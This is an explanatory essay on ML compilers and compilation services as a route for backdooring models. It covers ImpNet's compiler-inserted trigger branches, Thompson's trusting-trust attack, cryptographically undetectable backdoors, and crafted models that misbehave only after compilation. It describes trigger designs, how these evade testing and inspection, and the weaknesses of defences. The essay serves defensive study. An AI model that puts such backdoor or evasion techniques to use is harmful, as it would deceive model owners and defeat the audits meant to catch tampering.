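# Untrusted compilers and cloud compilation services for machine-learning models: the threat model and the limits of auditing

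## How a trained model is compiled, and who could tamper with it

A machine-learning compiler translates the description of a trained model into optimised code for a particular chip. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, in which people write and train models, can also run a model directly, one operation at a time, but a compiler can often fit the work better to the chip. In *Deep Learning Compilers*, Wen, Wang and Jiao (2026) measured speed-ups from none to eightfold on one NVIDIA graphics card, depending on the model. Well-known compilers include Apache TVM, Google's XLA, NVIDIA's TensorRT, and PyTorch's default compiler, TorchInductor.

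The compiler is one part of the toolchain, the software that turns a trained model into a running one. The toolchain also includes exporters, libraries, runtimes and the systems that build all these tools. The model's owner may get parts of it as a closed program from a chip vendor, as a prebuilt download, or as a cloud service such as Qualcomm AI Hub, which takes in a model and returns a file. Somebody who can alter one of those parts can change the model after its owner has tested it, perhaps without seeing the training data or the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Whether the owner would notice depends largely on what compilation normally changes.

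### From Python to machine code

Suppose a small image classifier reads a colour photograph and returns ten scores, one per class. It applies a convolution (small filters that slide across the picture), a batch normalisation (a rescaling based on averages from training) and a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), then repeats the sequence once. A final matrix multiplication produces the scores. After training, the owner has a file of weights and Python code that lists these operations.

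Compilation begins with graph capture, in which the compiler's front end turns the Python code into a computational graph. Each node in the graph is an operation, and each edge is a tensor, an array of numbers passed from one operation to the next. In PyTorch, the TorchDynamo component captures the graph by hooking into the Python interpreter (PyTorch documentation, *torch.compiler*, 2023). The front end also checks that the array shapes fit together and splits complicated operations into simpler ones. The resulting graph is an intermediate representation, a form of the model that the compiler works on between the original code and machine code.

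At the graph level, the compiler simplifies the model by computing in advance whatever depends only on constants, deleting operations that do not affect the output, and fusing neighbouring operations so that intermediate results do not have to be written to memory and read back. For example, it can fuse the classifier's convolution and normalisation. For a single number x, the convolution gives wx + b, where w is a weight and b a constant. The normalisation, in its simplest form, subtracts a mean m and divides by a standard deviation s. A single step with weight w/s and constant (b − m)/s gives the same result. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes TVM doing this to a model with two operations, simplifying (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 to 0.1x + 0.2. The function is mathematically unchanged, but the compiled model can hold different weights from the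 trained one, so an owner who compared the two sets could find differences even if nobody had tampered with the compilation.

The operator-level representation, below the graph, spells out each operation as loops over memory. Here the compiler chooses the order of the loops, cuts large arrays into tiles that fit in fast memory, and divides the work among parallel units. Around this stage it may also change how pixels and colour channels are arranged in memory, or lower the precision from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 16-bit ones or 8-bit integers. Even at the same precision, changing the order of operations can change the result, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the machine works from left to right, because rounding removes the 1, but gives 1 if the machine subtracts the two large numbers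 first.

The back end then generates code for the chip. For a GPU, this code is a set of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation or a fused group of operations. Some compilers try several variants on the real hardware and keep the fastest, so compiling the same model twice may produce different files even when nobody has tampered with either compilation. The last step to machine code usually goes through a conventional compiler such as LLVM, as Wen and colleagues note, so anyone who trusts the model compiler is also trusting the conventional one. Finally, a runtime loads the result, sets aside memory, passes in each photograph and calls the kernels in order.

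Compilation changes a model's outputs slightly. Wen and colleagues compiled a two-layer block of convolutions and normalisations, much like the middle of the classifier, without reducing its precision. Its outputs differed from the uncompiled version's by at most 0.0000548. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, on a CPU and on a GPU, and compared the outputs on 100 random test images each time. The scores changed in every case, always by less than a millionth, and the predicted class never changed. They distinguish three standards for a compilation: identical scores on every possible input, the same predicted class on every possible input, and the same predicted class on a finite sample. The compilers failed the first standard and met the third. An owner would want the second, but testing cannot establish it because nobody can try every photograph.

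### Just in time or ahead of time

PyTorch usually compiles a model just in time, meaning that the compiler runs on the machine that uses the model, at the first call. When Wen and colleagues measured a convolution block, the first call took about two and a half seconds and later calls took less than a millisecond each. Compiling the block would save time overall only after about 28,600 calls. If the compiler specialises its code to the shape of the input, each new shape triggers another compilation. An owner whose classifier accepts photographs in four sizes may therefore be running four compiled versions, and a test of one version does not cover the others.

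Ahead-of-time compilation happens once, on a build machine, and produces a compiled artefact, the file that the owner deploys. PyTorch's *AOTInductor* (2025) describes how to export the model to a graph, compile the graph into a shared library (machine code that another program can load), and run it from C++ on a server without Python. PyTorch's *Ahead-of-Time Compilation with torch.compile* (2026) documents a newer, still experimental option that saves an artefact that other machines load back into Python.

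Just-in-time compilation puts the compiler on every production machine, where a tampered package would act each time it compiled a model. Ahead-of-time compilation puts the risk mostly on the build machine and produces a file that defenders can sign, store and open. PyTorch's *PT2 Archive Spec* (2025) describes this file as an ordinary zip archive containing a shared library, the C++ source generated for that library, GPU binaries, the raw weights and the graph in a readable text format. Clean source doesn't prove that the package is safe, because the processor executes the library and the GPU binaries, and an altered compiler could write clean C++ next to an altered library. One package can also contain the output of two compilers, since PyTorch's *AOTInductor Deployment* describes how TensorRT may compile some parts of a graph and AOTInductor the rest.

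### Backdoors, triggers and the places to look

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a secret condition, and a trigger is the input pattern that activates it. A backdoored version of the classifier might score ordinary photographs exactly as before but assign any photograph with a particular faint pixel pattern to class 7. Early researchers often planted backdoors by poisoning the training data or editing the weights.

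A backdoor can also be built into the model's structure, as an extra branch in the graph, where it is harder to remove. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports an experiment in which Langford and colleagues reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. The structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a weight-based one. A compiler can add such a branch after training and testing are over. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified the TVM compiler to do this.

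Clifford and colleagues also mapped the whole path from raw data to running model and marked 24 points where a defender could inspect it. A shorter list is enough to cover tampering during compilation. The right-hand column of the table is for the case where somebody has altered the compiler to plant a backdoor.

| Where to look | What is there | What the tampering leaves there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Images and labels | Nothing |
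| Trained weights | The numbers saved after training | Nothing |
| Graph | The operations, before and during compilation | Perhaps an extra branch, if the printed graph is complete |
| Compiler source | The program as people wrote it | The alteration, unless it exists only in the binary |
| Compiler binary | The program that actually runs | The alteration, in machine code |
| Compiled artefact | Machine code and weights for one model | The backdoor, among many legitimate changes |
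| Outputs | Scores for whatever inputs the owner tries | Nothing until a trigger arrives |

Much of the existing backdoor detection examines the first two rows. Inspecting the graph seems more promising, but human reviewers are not good at it. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected sub-graph. Any graph printed during compilation also comes from the compiler under suspicion. The outputs can be checked with a reference run, in which the owner runs the original, uncompiled model on the same inputs and compares the results. This catches clumsy tampering, but the comparison has to tolerate small rounding differences, and it will miss a backdoor whose trigger is not among the test inputs.

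### Thompson's compiler

The map by Clifford and colleagues has an entry for the compiler's source code but none for the compiler's own binary. The reason to add one is an argument in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984).

Suppose someone changes a C compiler so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that opens any account. Anyone who reads the compiler's source will spot this, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles itself. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs the binary, and restores the source to its clean state. From then on, the installed binary compiles the clean compiler source into another altered compiler, and the clean login source into an altered login program. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny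 will protect you" from untrusted code. The same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a chip's microcode.

Thompson had actually built his backdoored compiler by June 1975, according to research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), a blog post whose author asked Thompson for the original code and ran it. The change consisted of 99 lines of code and a short script. Another Unix group took a copy in what Thompson described as a controlled release, and noticed something was wrong only because a bug made the compiler grow by a byte each time it compiled itself.

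*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes an answer developed since then, diverse double-compiling. In the simple case of a compiler that compiles itself, the defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file matches the suspect binary bit for bit, the binary corresponds to its source. The method requires the suspect compiler to give the same output every time for the same input. Wheeler says that the proof is limited, because a match lets people read the source instead of the binary but doesn't remove the need to read it.

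This could help an owner who uses an open-source model compiler, but an owner who uses a vendor's closed one has no source to start from. A closed compiler also makes the attacker's job easier. Thompson needed the self-copying trick only to fool people who could read and rebuild the source, so anyone who ships a closed binary can leave the alteration in without using the trick.

### Three adversaries

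The *compiler attacker* alters a component of the toolchain. The *model supplier* leaves the toolchain alone and provides a model crafted to behave well until an honest compiler has processed it. Chen and colleagues built such models by exploiting the rounding differences described above, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) similarly exploits differences between chips. The *intruder* breaks into the machines that build or run the code, or shares them as a tenant, one of several customers on the same cloud hardware. One person can fill more than one of these roles. For example, an intruder who tampers with a popular compiler on its build server becomes a compiler attacker for everyone who downloads the next version.

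Clifford and colleagues assume that the compiler attacker fully controls the compiler, or at least the part that serves one type of chip. They say the attacker could get this control by distributing a ready-compiled model, distributing the compiler as a binary or a hosted service, or contributing a new back end or optimisation pass to an open-source project and hoping that the reviewers miss the extra code.

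The attacker writes the malicious code without having seen the victim's training data, weights or architecture. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about a malicious runtime extension, whose author knows only the framework's public code. Once the victim uses the tool, the compiler receives the whole graph, including the input shape and the number of classes. It usually receives the weights too, because fusing a convolution with a normalisation means recalculating them. There are exceptions, such as a PyTorch precompile function that stores no weights in its output. The owner supplies them again at run time, and the generated code then handles them. The compiler may also receive example inputs, although random numbers of the right shape are often enough. It does not receive the training set, and in many cases it does not receive the class names either,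 so the attacker may be able to make the model predict class 7 without knowing what class 7 means.

How much a runtime extension can reach depends on where it sits. In ONNX Runtime, Rahaman and colleagues could read and change weights and gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) while the victim was training. A TensorRT plug-in, by contrast, receives only the inputs of its own operation.

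To use a backdoor, the compiler attacker must also get the trigger into an input at run time. They can do this through a public upload form, but usually not through a camera above a factory conveyor belt, unless they can place an object on the belt. The trigger must then survive any cropping, resizing or compression applied to the image before it reaches the model.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker's goal could be any of three distinct ones. Only one of them, changing the model's outputs, calls for a trigger, and a cruder attacker could change outputs without one, for instance by making the model slightly worse for everyone.

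If the owner uploads the model to a compilation service, stealing it is easy because the operator already has a copy. If the compiler runs on the owner's premises, the attacker has to get the information out covertly. Rahaman and colleagues targeted only the settings the owner had used in training, and hid them in the released model's weights or in its answers to certain questions.

The remaining goal, taking over the machine that runs the model (the host), requires no knowledge of machine learning. A compiled artefact contains machine code that runs with the loading program's permissions, so a malicious artefact can try anything that other malware can. This kind of attack is also the easiest to detect. Rahaman and colleagues kept their extension from opening network connections or starting other programs because ordinary monitoring is designed to catch those actions. Such monitoring would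 record nothing unusual if a backdoor only altered a few scores.

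## ImpNet: a compiler that adds a hidden branch to the model

Clifford and colleagues first described ImpNet, a backdoor inserted by the compiler, in 2022. An earlier attack on compiled models, DeepPayload (2021), reverse-engineered a finished binary and added a backdoor to it. ImpNet moves the tampering into the compiler, so a single alteration can affect every model the compiler processes.

### Three ways to reach a victim

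The simplest scenario is the *precompiled model*, which the victim downloads and runs. Clifford and colleagues call this a small step from downloading a trained model, which is routine, and note that applications usually ship with models that are at least partly compiled. The attacker could just as easily supply a model with an older kind of backdoor, such as one from poisoned training data, but a branch added during compilation is harder to find and doesn't change ordinary results.

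In the *binary compiler* scenario, victims compile their own models, but with a compiler that they installed as a binary, found on their device or rent from a third party. Clifford and colleagues expect this attack to work on most users because modern compilers are hard to audit, especially if they are proprietary. Unlike people who download a precompiled model, these victims still have the original and can compare it with the compiler's output.

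In the *new back end or optimisation pass* scenario, the attacker hides the insertion code in useful code, such as support for a new chip. Success depends on whether the open-source project's maintainers accept binary files without source, whether they read every line, and whether they are satisfied once the new code performs as expected. Clifford and colleagues single out MLIR, a framework for building compilers, because it lets users plug in modules maintained by outsiders.

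### How the branch works

ImpNet's branch runs from the model's input straight to its output. A detector checks each input for the trigger and produces a number q, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If f(x) is the honest output for an input x, and m is the output that the attacker wants, the altered model returns

(1 − q) · f(x) + q · m

For an ordinary photograph, q is 0 and the formula reduces to f(x). Multiplying by one and adding zero are exact in floating-point arithmetic, so this step adds no rounding error that a comparison with a reference run could detect. For a triggered photograph, q is 1 and the attacker's scores, m, replace the model's. In a ten-class image classifier, m could be a list of ten scores in which class 7 has by far the highest.

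None of this depends on what the model has learned, because the detector only compares parts of the input with one another, and m only needs the right number of entries, which the compiler can read from the graph. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, had already identified a link between input and output as a main principle for building backdoors into a model's architecture. According to Clifford and colleagues, that earlier version could not force a particular wrong answer. ImpNet can, because the compiler adds the branch after training, when the meaning of each output is already fixed.

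The compiler also has to choose a trigger that suits the model. Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the ImpNet paper, explains that the compiler does this by recognising whether the model processes images or text, then using a trigger that is covert and general enough for that type (quoted in Schneier, 2022, *Inserting a Backdoor into a Machine-Learning System*).

ImpNet's triggers are patterns of repetition. In text, the pattern is the spacing between repeats of one word, such as "and". The attacker can write a passage with the right spacing or insert blank Braille characters into an existing text. These characters look like spaces in many typefaces, but the model's text-processing step converts them into its marker for unknown text. In an image, the pattern is a 10-by-10 patch in which some pixels share the same colour value and others differ from it by a single step, too little for a person to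 notice. The pattern can appear anywhere in the input, and the attacker need not choose the repeated word or colour in advance.

### Results in TVM

Clifford and colleagues altered TVM and compiled image and text models with it. In their examples, an image model labelled a photograph of a tabby cat "lion", and a text classifier labelled a threatening message harmless. The trigger worked 100% of the time, accuracy on clean inputs did not fall, and the effect on speed was negligible. They compare this with BadNets, an early backdoor planted through poisoned training data, which they list at about 93% success with a 2.4% loss of accuracy, although the models and datasets differed. The perfect scores follow almost directly from the formula. They confirm that the branch survived optimisation and ran correctly, but they are little evidence of whether a defender would find it.

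The compilation mode affects how easily a defender can inspect the compiled model's graph. TVM can turn the whole model into machine code, or it can write the top-level graph to a JSON file that a runtime follows. Clifford and colleagues used machine code because a defender would find it much harder to reconstruct the graph from it. A model owner could choose the JSON file instead and read it. The branch would have to appear there or inside one of the functions that the file calls.

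The demonstration also does not test the back-end scenario. The working version inserted the branch at the graph level, but a malicious back end receives the model only after the compiler has turned the graph into loops over memory. Clifford and colleagues say the branch can be inserted at that level too, but they report no results for it.

ImpNet does describe a variant for that later level that would be harder to spot. Two threads, one with the honest result and one with the attacker's, would write to the same place in memory. The malicious thread would run slower when the trigger was present, so it would write last and overwrite the honest result. Someone reading the code would find no explicit instruction to switch outputs. The variant did not work in TVM, which turned the parallel loops into sequential ones, and it remains only a design.

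### What black-box testing can find

In differential testing, the owner gives the same inputs to the original and compiled models and compares the outputs. This is a good way to measure ordinary errors. If an owner tries 100,000 typical inputs and finds no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 such inputs. The figure does not cover inputs an attacker has prepared. Clifford and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for their text trigger and found no matches, so even a very large test set of ordinary writing would probably miss it.

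A tester who knew the style of the trigger could search for it. Clifford and colleagues assume that this tester also knows how many repeats to expect and how far apart they can be. With seven gaps of one to nine words each, there are 9^7 = 4,782,969 possible patterns, or about 22 bits of entropy (each bit doubles the number of possibilities). A tester who tried a million different patterns would have about a 21% chance of hitting the right one.

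That isn't much protection, because a tester running a thousand texts per second could try every pattern in about 80 minutes. The trigger may start anywhere in the text, so a 500-word passage has room for nearly 80 overlapping patterns, and about 60,000 carefully arranged passages would cover them all. There may be even fewer patterns, because Clifford and colleagues define the seven as the total number of "and"s, which would leave only six gaps and 531,441 patterns. They say only that 22 bits would put off a "casual defender". The attacker could use fourteen gaps, which would give about 23 trillion possibilities, but the longer pattern would make the writing more conspicuous.

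Knowing the style of the image trigger does not make a search for it feasible. The patch has 100 pixels in three colour channels, and each value either matches the repeated colour or does not, which gives 300 bits, or about 2 × 10^90 patterns. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 46,225 positions for such a patch, but testing all of them at once would reduce the search by only about 16 of the 300 bits.

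### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptography can make this practical limit provable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company adds a check based on digital signatures, which need a secret key to create but only a public key to verify. The check treats one part of each loan application as a message and another as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the check sets the model's output. The model contains only the public key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, whether it queries both models or reads the backdoored one in full.

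The construction works on any classifier and needs no training data, so a malicious compiler could in principle add it in place of ImpNet's pattern detector. A defender who found the signature check in the machine code could not use it to work out the trigger, as they can with ImpNet's detector. Even a collection of triggered inputs would not help anyone forge a new one. Anyone who can read the model's structure can still see the check, so the theorem rules out testing as a defence but not inspection.

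Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors by tampering only with the random numbers that training starts from. No efficient algorithm can tell a model backdoored this way from a clean one, even with the full weights and the training data. The result covers networks with one hidden layer, and later researchers have tried to extend it. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models*, give a general strategy for neural networks, but it relies on a form of cryptographic obfuscation that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, which holds even against unlimited computing power, but only for networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input. They also point out a flaw in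 one of the 2022 constructions that lets an outsider without the key produce stronger adversarial examples (inputs crafted to mislead the model) than the key allows.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) work with models closer to those people use. They alter a few weights in a pretrained image classifier and hide the changes with random noise. Distinguishing the backdoored model from an equally noisy clean one is at least as hard as a statistical problem that researchers believe is intractable. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time.

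These results concern a customer who has only the delivered model. An owner who sends a model to a compiler still has the original to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues' changes lower accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which running both models on a few thousand images would probably reveal. The original also helps with the problem studied in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), where a defender receives a model and one input and has to judge whether that input activates a backdoor. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do this for every program of reasonable size. But that result assumes the defender doesn't have the original function, and an owner who has it can run it on the suspicious input and compare the answers.

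*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples cannot have this kind of protection. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could repeat the attacker's training and learn the same trigger rule. The proof does not apply to a malicious compiler, because the compiler writes its rule directly into the program.

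### Weighing the defences

Inspecting the training data or the weights cannot reveal ImpNet. Searching for a small change to the input that flips the prediction cannot reveal it either, because ImpNet's detector returns 0 until every part of the pattern matches, so a partial match does nothing to guide the search.

Metamorphic testing, a way of finding compiler bugs, misses the hidden branch for a related reason. The tester rewrites a model in ways that should not affect its outputs, compiles each version and checks that the outputs agree. An altered compiler adds the same branch to every version, but the branch stays inactive during the tests, so the outputs still agree.

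Disturbing the input is a more promising defence. Clifford and colleagues say that JPEG compression or a little random noise could disable the published image trigger, which depends on exact pixel values. Predictable preprocessing is a weaker defence, because the attacker can prepare an input in which the trigger appears only after preprocessing. They also suggest counter-measures for the attacker, such as building error correction into the trigger, but they tested neither the defence nor the counter-measures.

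The owner can also detect an attack by running the model twice on each input, once with slight noise added, and raising an alarm if the answers are completely different. This doubles the time or the hardware needed. The two runs also have to stay separate, because if the owner compiled them together as one program, the compiler could add a backdoor to the combined version.

Both noise-based methods are weak because they assume a fragile trigger. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a similar defence that averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. They found that the defender needs to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that evades the defence. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious model can give wrong answers for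 the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging over it still returns the wrong answer.

Their alternative is to ask the model about inputs far from the suspicious one. For example, to add x and y with a program that might contain a backdoor, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. Each question looks random, so it is unlikely to contain the trigger, and repeating the process and taking the majority answer makes errors even rarer. This removes the backdoor without having to find it or see the program's code. But the method requires a mathematical rule connecting the answers to different questions. The proofs cover tasks whose true answers are close to, for example, a linear or polynomial function, and recognising cats in photographs has no obvious rule of that kind.

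Another approach is for the owner to compile each layer separately and join the layers afterwards. No single compilation then includes both the model's input and its final output, so the compiler cannot link them directly. Clifford and colleagues think this might stop ImpNet, but that an attacker could get around it by having each layer copy the trigger into an unimportant part of its output. Using a different compiler for each layer would make this harder, but they advise against it because each additional compiler gives attackers another target. Separate compilation also makes the model somewhat slower, because the compiler can no longer fuse operations across layers.

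Reviewing the compiler's source could expose the insertion code if the attacker contributed it openly. Automated analysis would probably miss it, because such tools look for mistakes like buffer overflows, and this code has none. Someone would have to read the source line by line to notice that the code does something unexpected, and compiler teams rarely do that. A cryptographic signature on the compiler or the model helps even less, because it confirms who released a file, but that person may have unknowingly used an altered tool.

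The remaining place to look for the backdoor is the compiled artefact. Clifford and colleagues opened an infected text model in Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into something closer to source code. The program's overall structure looked the same as before, but one function now called three additional functions to check for the trigger, which added about 600 lines to its original 12,000. One of the new functions had a name that referred to a sliding window, which offered a clue, but an attacker who distributes a precompiled model could remove the names. Ghidra could not recover the names of 114 functions in the file anyway. Clifford and colleagues conclude that finding the backdoor this way is intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the attack.

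This may be too pessimistic for an owner who has the original model. Six hundred lines are hard to hide from a reader who knows what the program should do, and an image classifier would rarely need to check its raw input for exact repeats. Better decompilers or AI tools could also make the code easier to read. A separate branch can be easy to remove once found. Childress and colleagues report that cutting out Bober-Irizar and colleagues' branch reduced the attack's success from 100% to 2% without hurting accuracy. The owner would then need a clean compiler, since the altered one would put the branch back.

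The owner can also use the original model to monitor the compiled one after deployment. Suppose the owner also sends a random 1% of live requests to the original and looks for large differences between the two outputs. Each triggered request has a 1% chance of being exposed, so an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of getting caught. The owner doesn't need to guess the trigger, and a more robust trigger wouldn't defeat the check. But the software running the original model must be uncompromised, and the check may detect the attack only after the damage is done.

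Clifford and colleagues consider none of the defences they examined sufficient. They urge people who use models in safety-critical systems to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that outsiders cannot verify. In a 2024 poster, they accept that the stronger checks they call for may reduce efficiency. Many owners would lose more than efficiency, because the only good compiler for their chip may be proprietary.

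### What the attacker still has to do

ImpNet's published triggers restrict how an attacker can deliver them. The image trigger needs a digital file whose pixels reach the model unchanged. A printed pattern held up to a camera would almost certainly fail, because lighting and sensor noise change pixel values by more than one step. Resizing or recompression on upload could also break the trigger. Text triggers are easier to deliver, since a moderation filter usually receives a message roughly as the user typed it. But a filter that strips unusual characters would stop the Braille version, and a passage with an "and" every few words reads oddly.

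The attacker also has to prefer a backdoor to stealing data or installing ordinary malware. A backdoor makes more sense if the model's decisions are valuable in themselves, the attacker can submit inputs repeatedly, and staying hidden matters more than getting results quickly. Content moderation and fraud screening meet these conditions better than most uses of machine learning.

Later research has mostly studied related problems. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the compiler is honest. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extend hidden branches to models that handle both images and text. Their branch adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values when the trigger appears, and adds zero otherwise. To defend against this, they propose auditing the executable logic that comes with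 a model, along with its internal values as it runs. But the attacker in their scenario changes the model's definition before release. A defender may therefore have readable code to audit, which they would not have if the branch existed only in machine code.

Independent tests of defences against ImpNet are scarce. Childress and colleagues reported in 2025 that benchmarks for backdoor detection had left insertion by a compiler "largely untested".

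There is weak evidence of similar branches outside the laboratory. In their survey, Childress and colleagues describe a scanner run by the security company Protect AI that examined 4.47 million model versions on the public platform Hugging Face. The scanner raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds across 51,700 models, and some of the warnings concerned possible backdoors in a model's structure. Childress and colleagues at one point call such findings the first confirmed cases of insertion by a compiler or export tool. Elsewhere they describe the findings only as suspicious files, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could activate the hidden branches.

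## Crafted models that misbehave only after an honest compiler has processed them

Using an official, unmodified compiler protects a model's owner from ImpNet, but not from a malicious model supplier. The supplier can choose weights that give correct answers when the owner runs the model directly, even on inputs that contain a trigger. After an ordinary compiler has optimised the model, the same trigger produces the supplier's chosen answer. Even thorough testing before compilation can miss the attack, and inspecting the compiler would not reveal it.

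The supplier must be able to train or fine-tune a model and publish it, for instance on Hugging Face. The supplier never touches the victim's toolchain, but it helps to know which compiler the victim will use. Most popular compilers are free to download, so the supplier can experiment with them in advance.

### Why the order of a sum matters

These attacks exploit the rounding errors that compilation normally causes. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Around 100 million the gap is 8, which is why (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1 but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. In the second calculation, the machine rounds the sum in brackets from −99,999,999 to −100,000,000. Both results follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic, so neither is a bug.

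A matrix multiplication can add up thousands of products, and a compiler may change the order of the additions, which can change the rounding errors. These errors are usually much smaller than 1. In an example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, the same PyTorch code squares 10,000 entries of 0.01 and adds up the squares, which should give exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 GPU returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905 because their kernels group the additions differently.

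### Near-ties and three kinds of equivalence

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a tiny error can change its decision only if the top two scores are nearly equal. Suppose compilation moves each score by at most a millionth. If the top two scores are 7.3 and 2.1, the decision stays the same. If they are 4.2000005 and 4.2000000, lowering the first by a millionth changes the decision to the second class. If no score moves by more than δ, the decision can change only when the top two scores are within 2δ of each other.

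Chen and colleagues set three standards for compiling an original model M into a compiled version C. *Semantic equivalence* means that M(x) = C(x) for every input x. *Decision equivalence* means that argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every input, where argmax is the class with the highest score. *Observable decision equivalence* requires the same class only on a finite sample, and is the only one that testing can confirm. A single counterexample disproves either of the others, but confirming them would take a mathematical proof.

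Even observable equivalence between the original and compiled models depends on the sample. The compilers passed a test of 100 images per model, but in Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the original and compiled versions of untampered models disagreed on up to six of 10,000 test images. An owner who runs a large comparison can therefore expect a few disagreements even when the compiler is honest.

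A numerical comparison of the original and compiled models' outputs can miss a changed prediction when the top scores are nearly tied. The bug-finding tool in *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) treats an original output value a and a compiled value b as matching if |a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|, where atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. With atol set to 0.0001, the near-tie above would pass, although the predicted class had changed. To catch the change, an owner would need to compare the classes as well as the scores.

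A supplier can create near-ties on purpose. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues choose an image and slightly alter a model's weights so that the image's top two scores almost tie. The model then classifies that image differently on two GPUs, without any trigger in the image. This worked more than 90% of the time for almost every pairing of five NVIDIA GPUs. But the supplier has to choose the images in advance, and the success rate fell below 50% when one model had to work for five images.

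### A backdoor that compilation switches on

To make a trigger that works on any picture, Chen and colleagues designed the network to enlarge the rounding difference. Activation functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, act as thresholds. In the crafted model, a triggered picture produces an internal value just below a threshold in the original version and just above it in the compiled one. The later layers are trained to output the supplier's chosen class whenever the value exceeds the threshold, so the final outputs of the two versions can differ greatly. An owner who measured δ on ordinary pictures would badly underestimate it for triggered ones.

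The researchers tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU. Before compilation, the models assigned triggered images to the chosen class about as often as chance would predict, roughly 10% of the time with ten classes. After compilation, they did so 96.6% to 100% of the time (rounded to 100% in the paper's abstract). On ordinary test images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.91% of the time, almost the same as for untampered models. The study won a Distinguished Paper Award at a leading security conference, according to Columbia University's *Security Research Recognized at IEEE S&P 2026*.

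Four backdoor detectors gave clearly worse scores to models with a conventional backdoor but found nothing unusual in the uncompiled crafted models, which is not very surprising because the trigger has no effect before compilation. Chen and colleagues don't report running the detectors on the compiled versions. An owner could run one of them, STRIP, on a compiled model, because it perturbs the inputs and measures how the predictions vary. Another, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct the trigger using gradients, which a compiled binary usually can't supply.

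The crafted models were 0.3 to 3 percentage points less accurate than clean ones. An owner with a clean model of the same design might notice the difference, but someone who downloads a model usually has only the supplier's version.

A supplier who guesses the wrong compiler may still succeed. The trigger in one model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU worked 100% of the time in all six combinations of compiler and hardware, although triggers in other models transferred much less consistently. A supplier can also target a single combination. Chen and colleagues tuned one model to PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, where the trigger worked 99.8% of the time, but it did no better than chance in the other five combinations. An owner who tested only those five would not have discovered that the trigger worked in the sixth.

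The method also worked with TensorRT and with a compiler based on MLIR. It succeeded 99% of the time on text classifiers. The trigger for these could be an innocent-looking sentence, such as a disclaimer that a review gives only the writer's personal opinion.

### Natural triggers in popular models

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft image classifier with more than 220 million downloads. These models are not known to have been tampered with. For each model, the researchers started from 100 photographs and adjusted the pixels until the top two scores nearly tied. If compilation then changed the predicted class, they replaced as many pixels as they could with random values while the class still changed at least 80% of the time. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found one in 31 of the 100 models.

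This disproves decision equivalence for those 31 models. It doesn't establish it for the other 69, where a better search might have succeeded.

These inputs are not really backdoors, because nobody planted them and any classifier has inputs for which the scores of two classes tie. The triggers are also large. In one published example, the researchers could randomise 25,373 pixels without disabling the trigger, which still leaves about half the picture fixed if it had the usual 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who controls that much of a picture could more easily make an ordinary adversarial example that fools both versions of the model.

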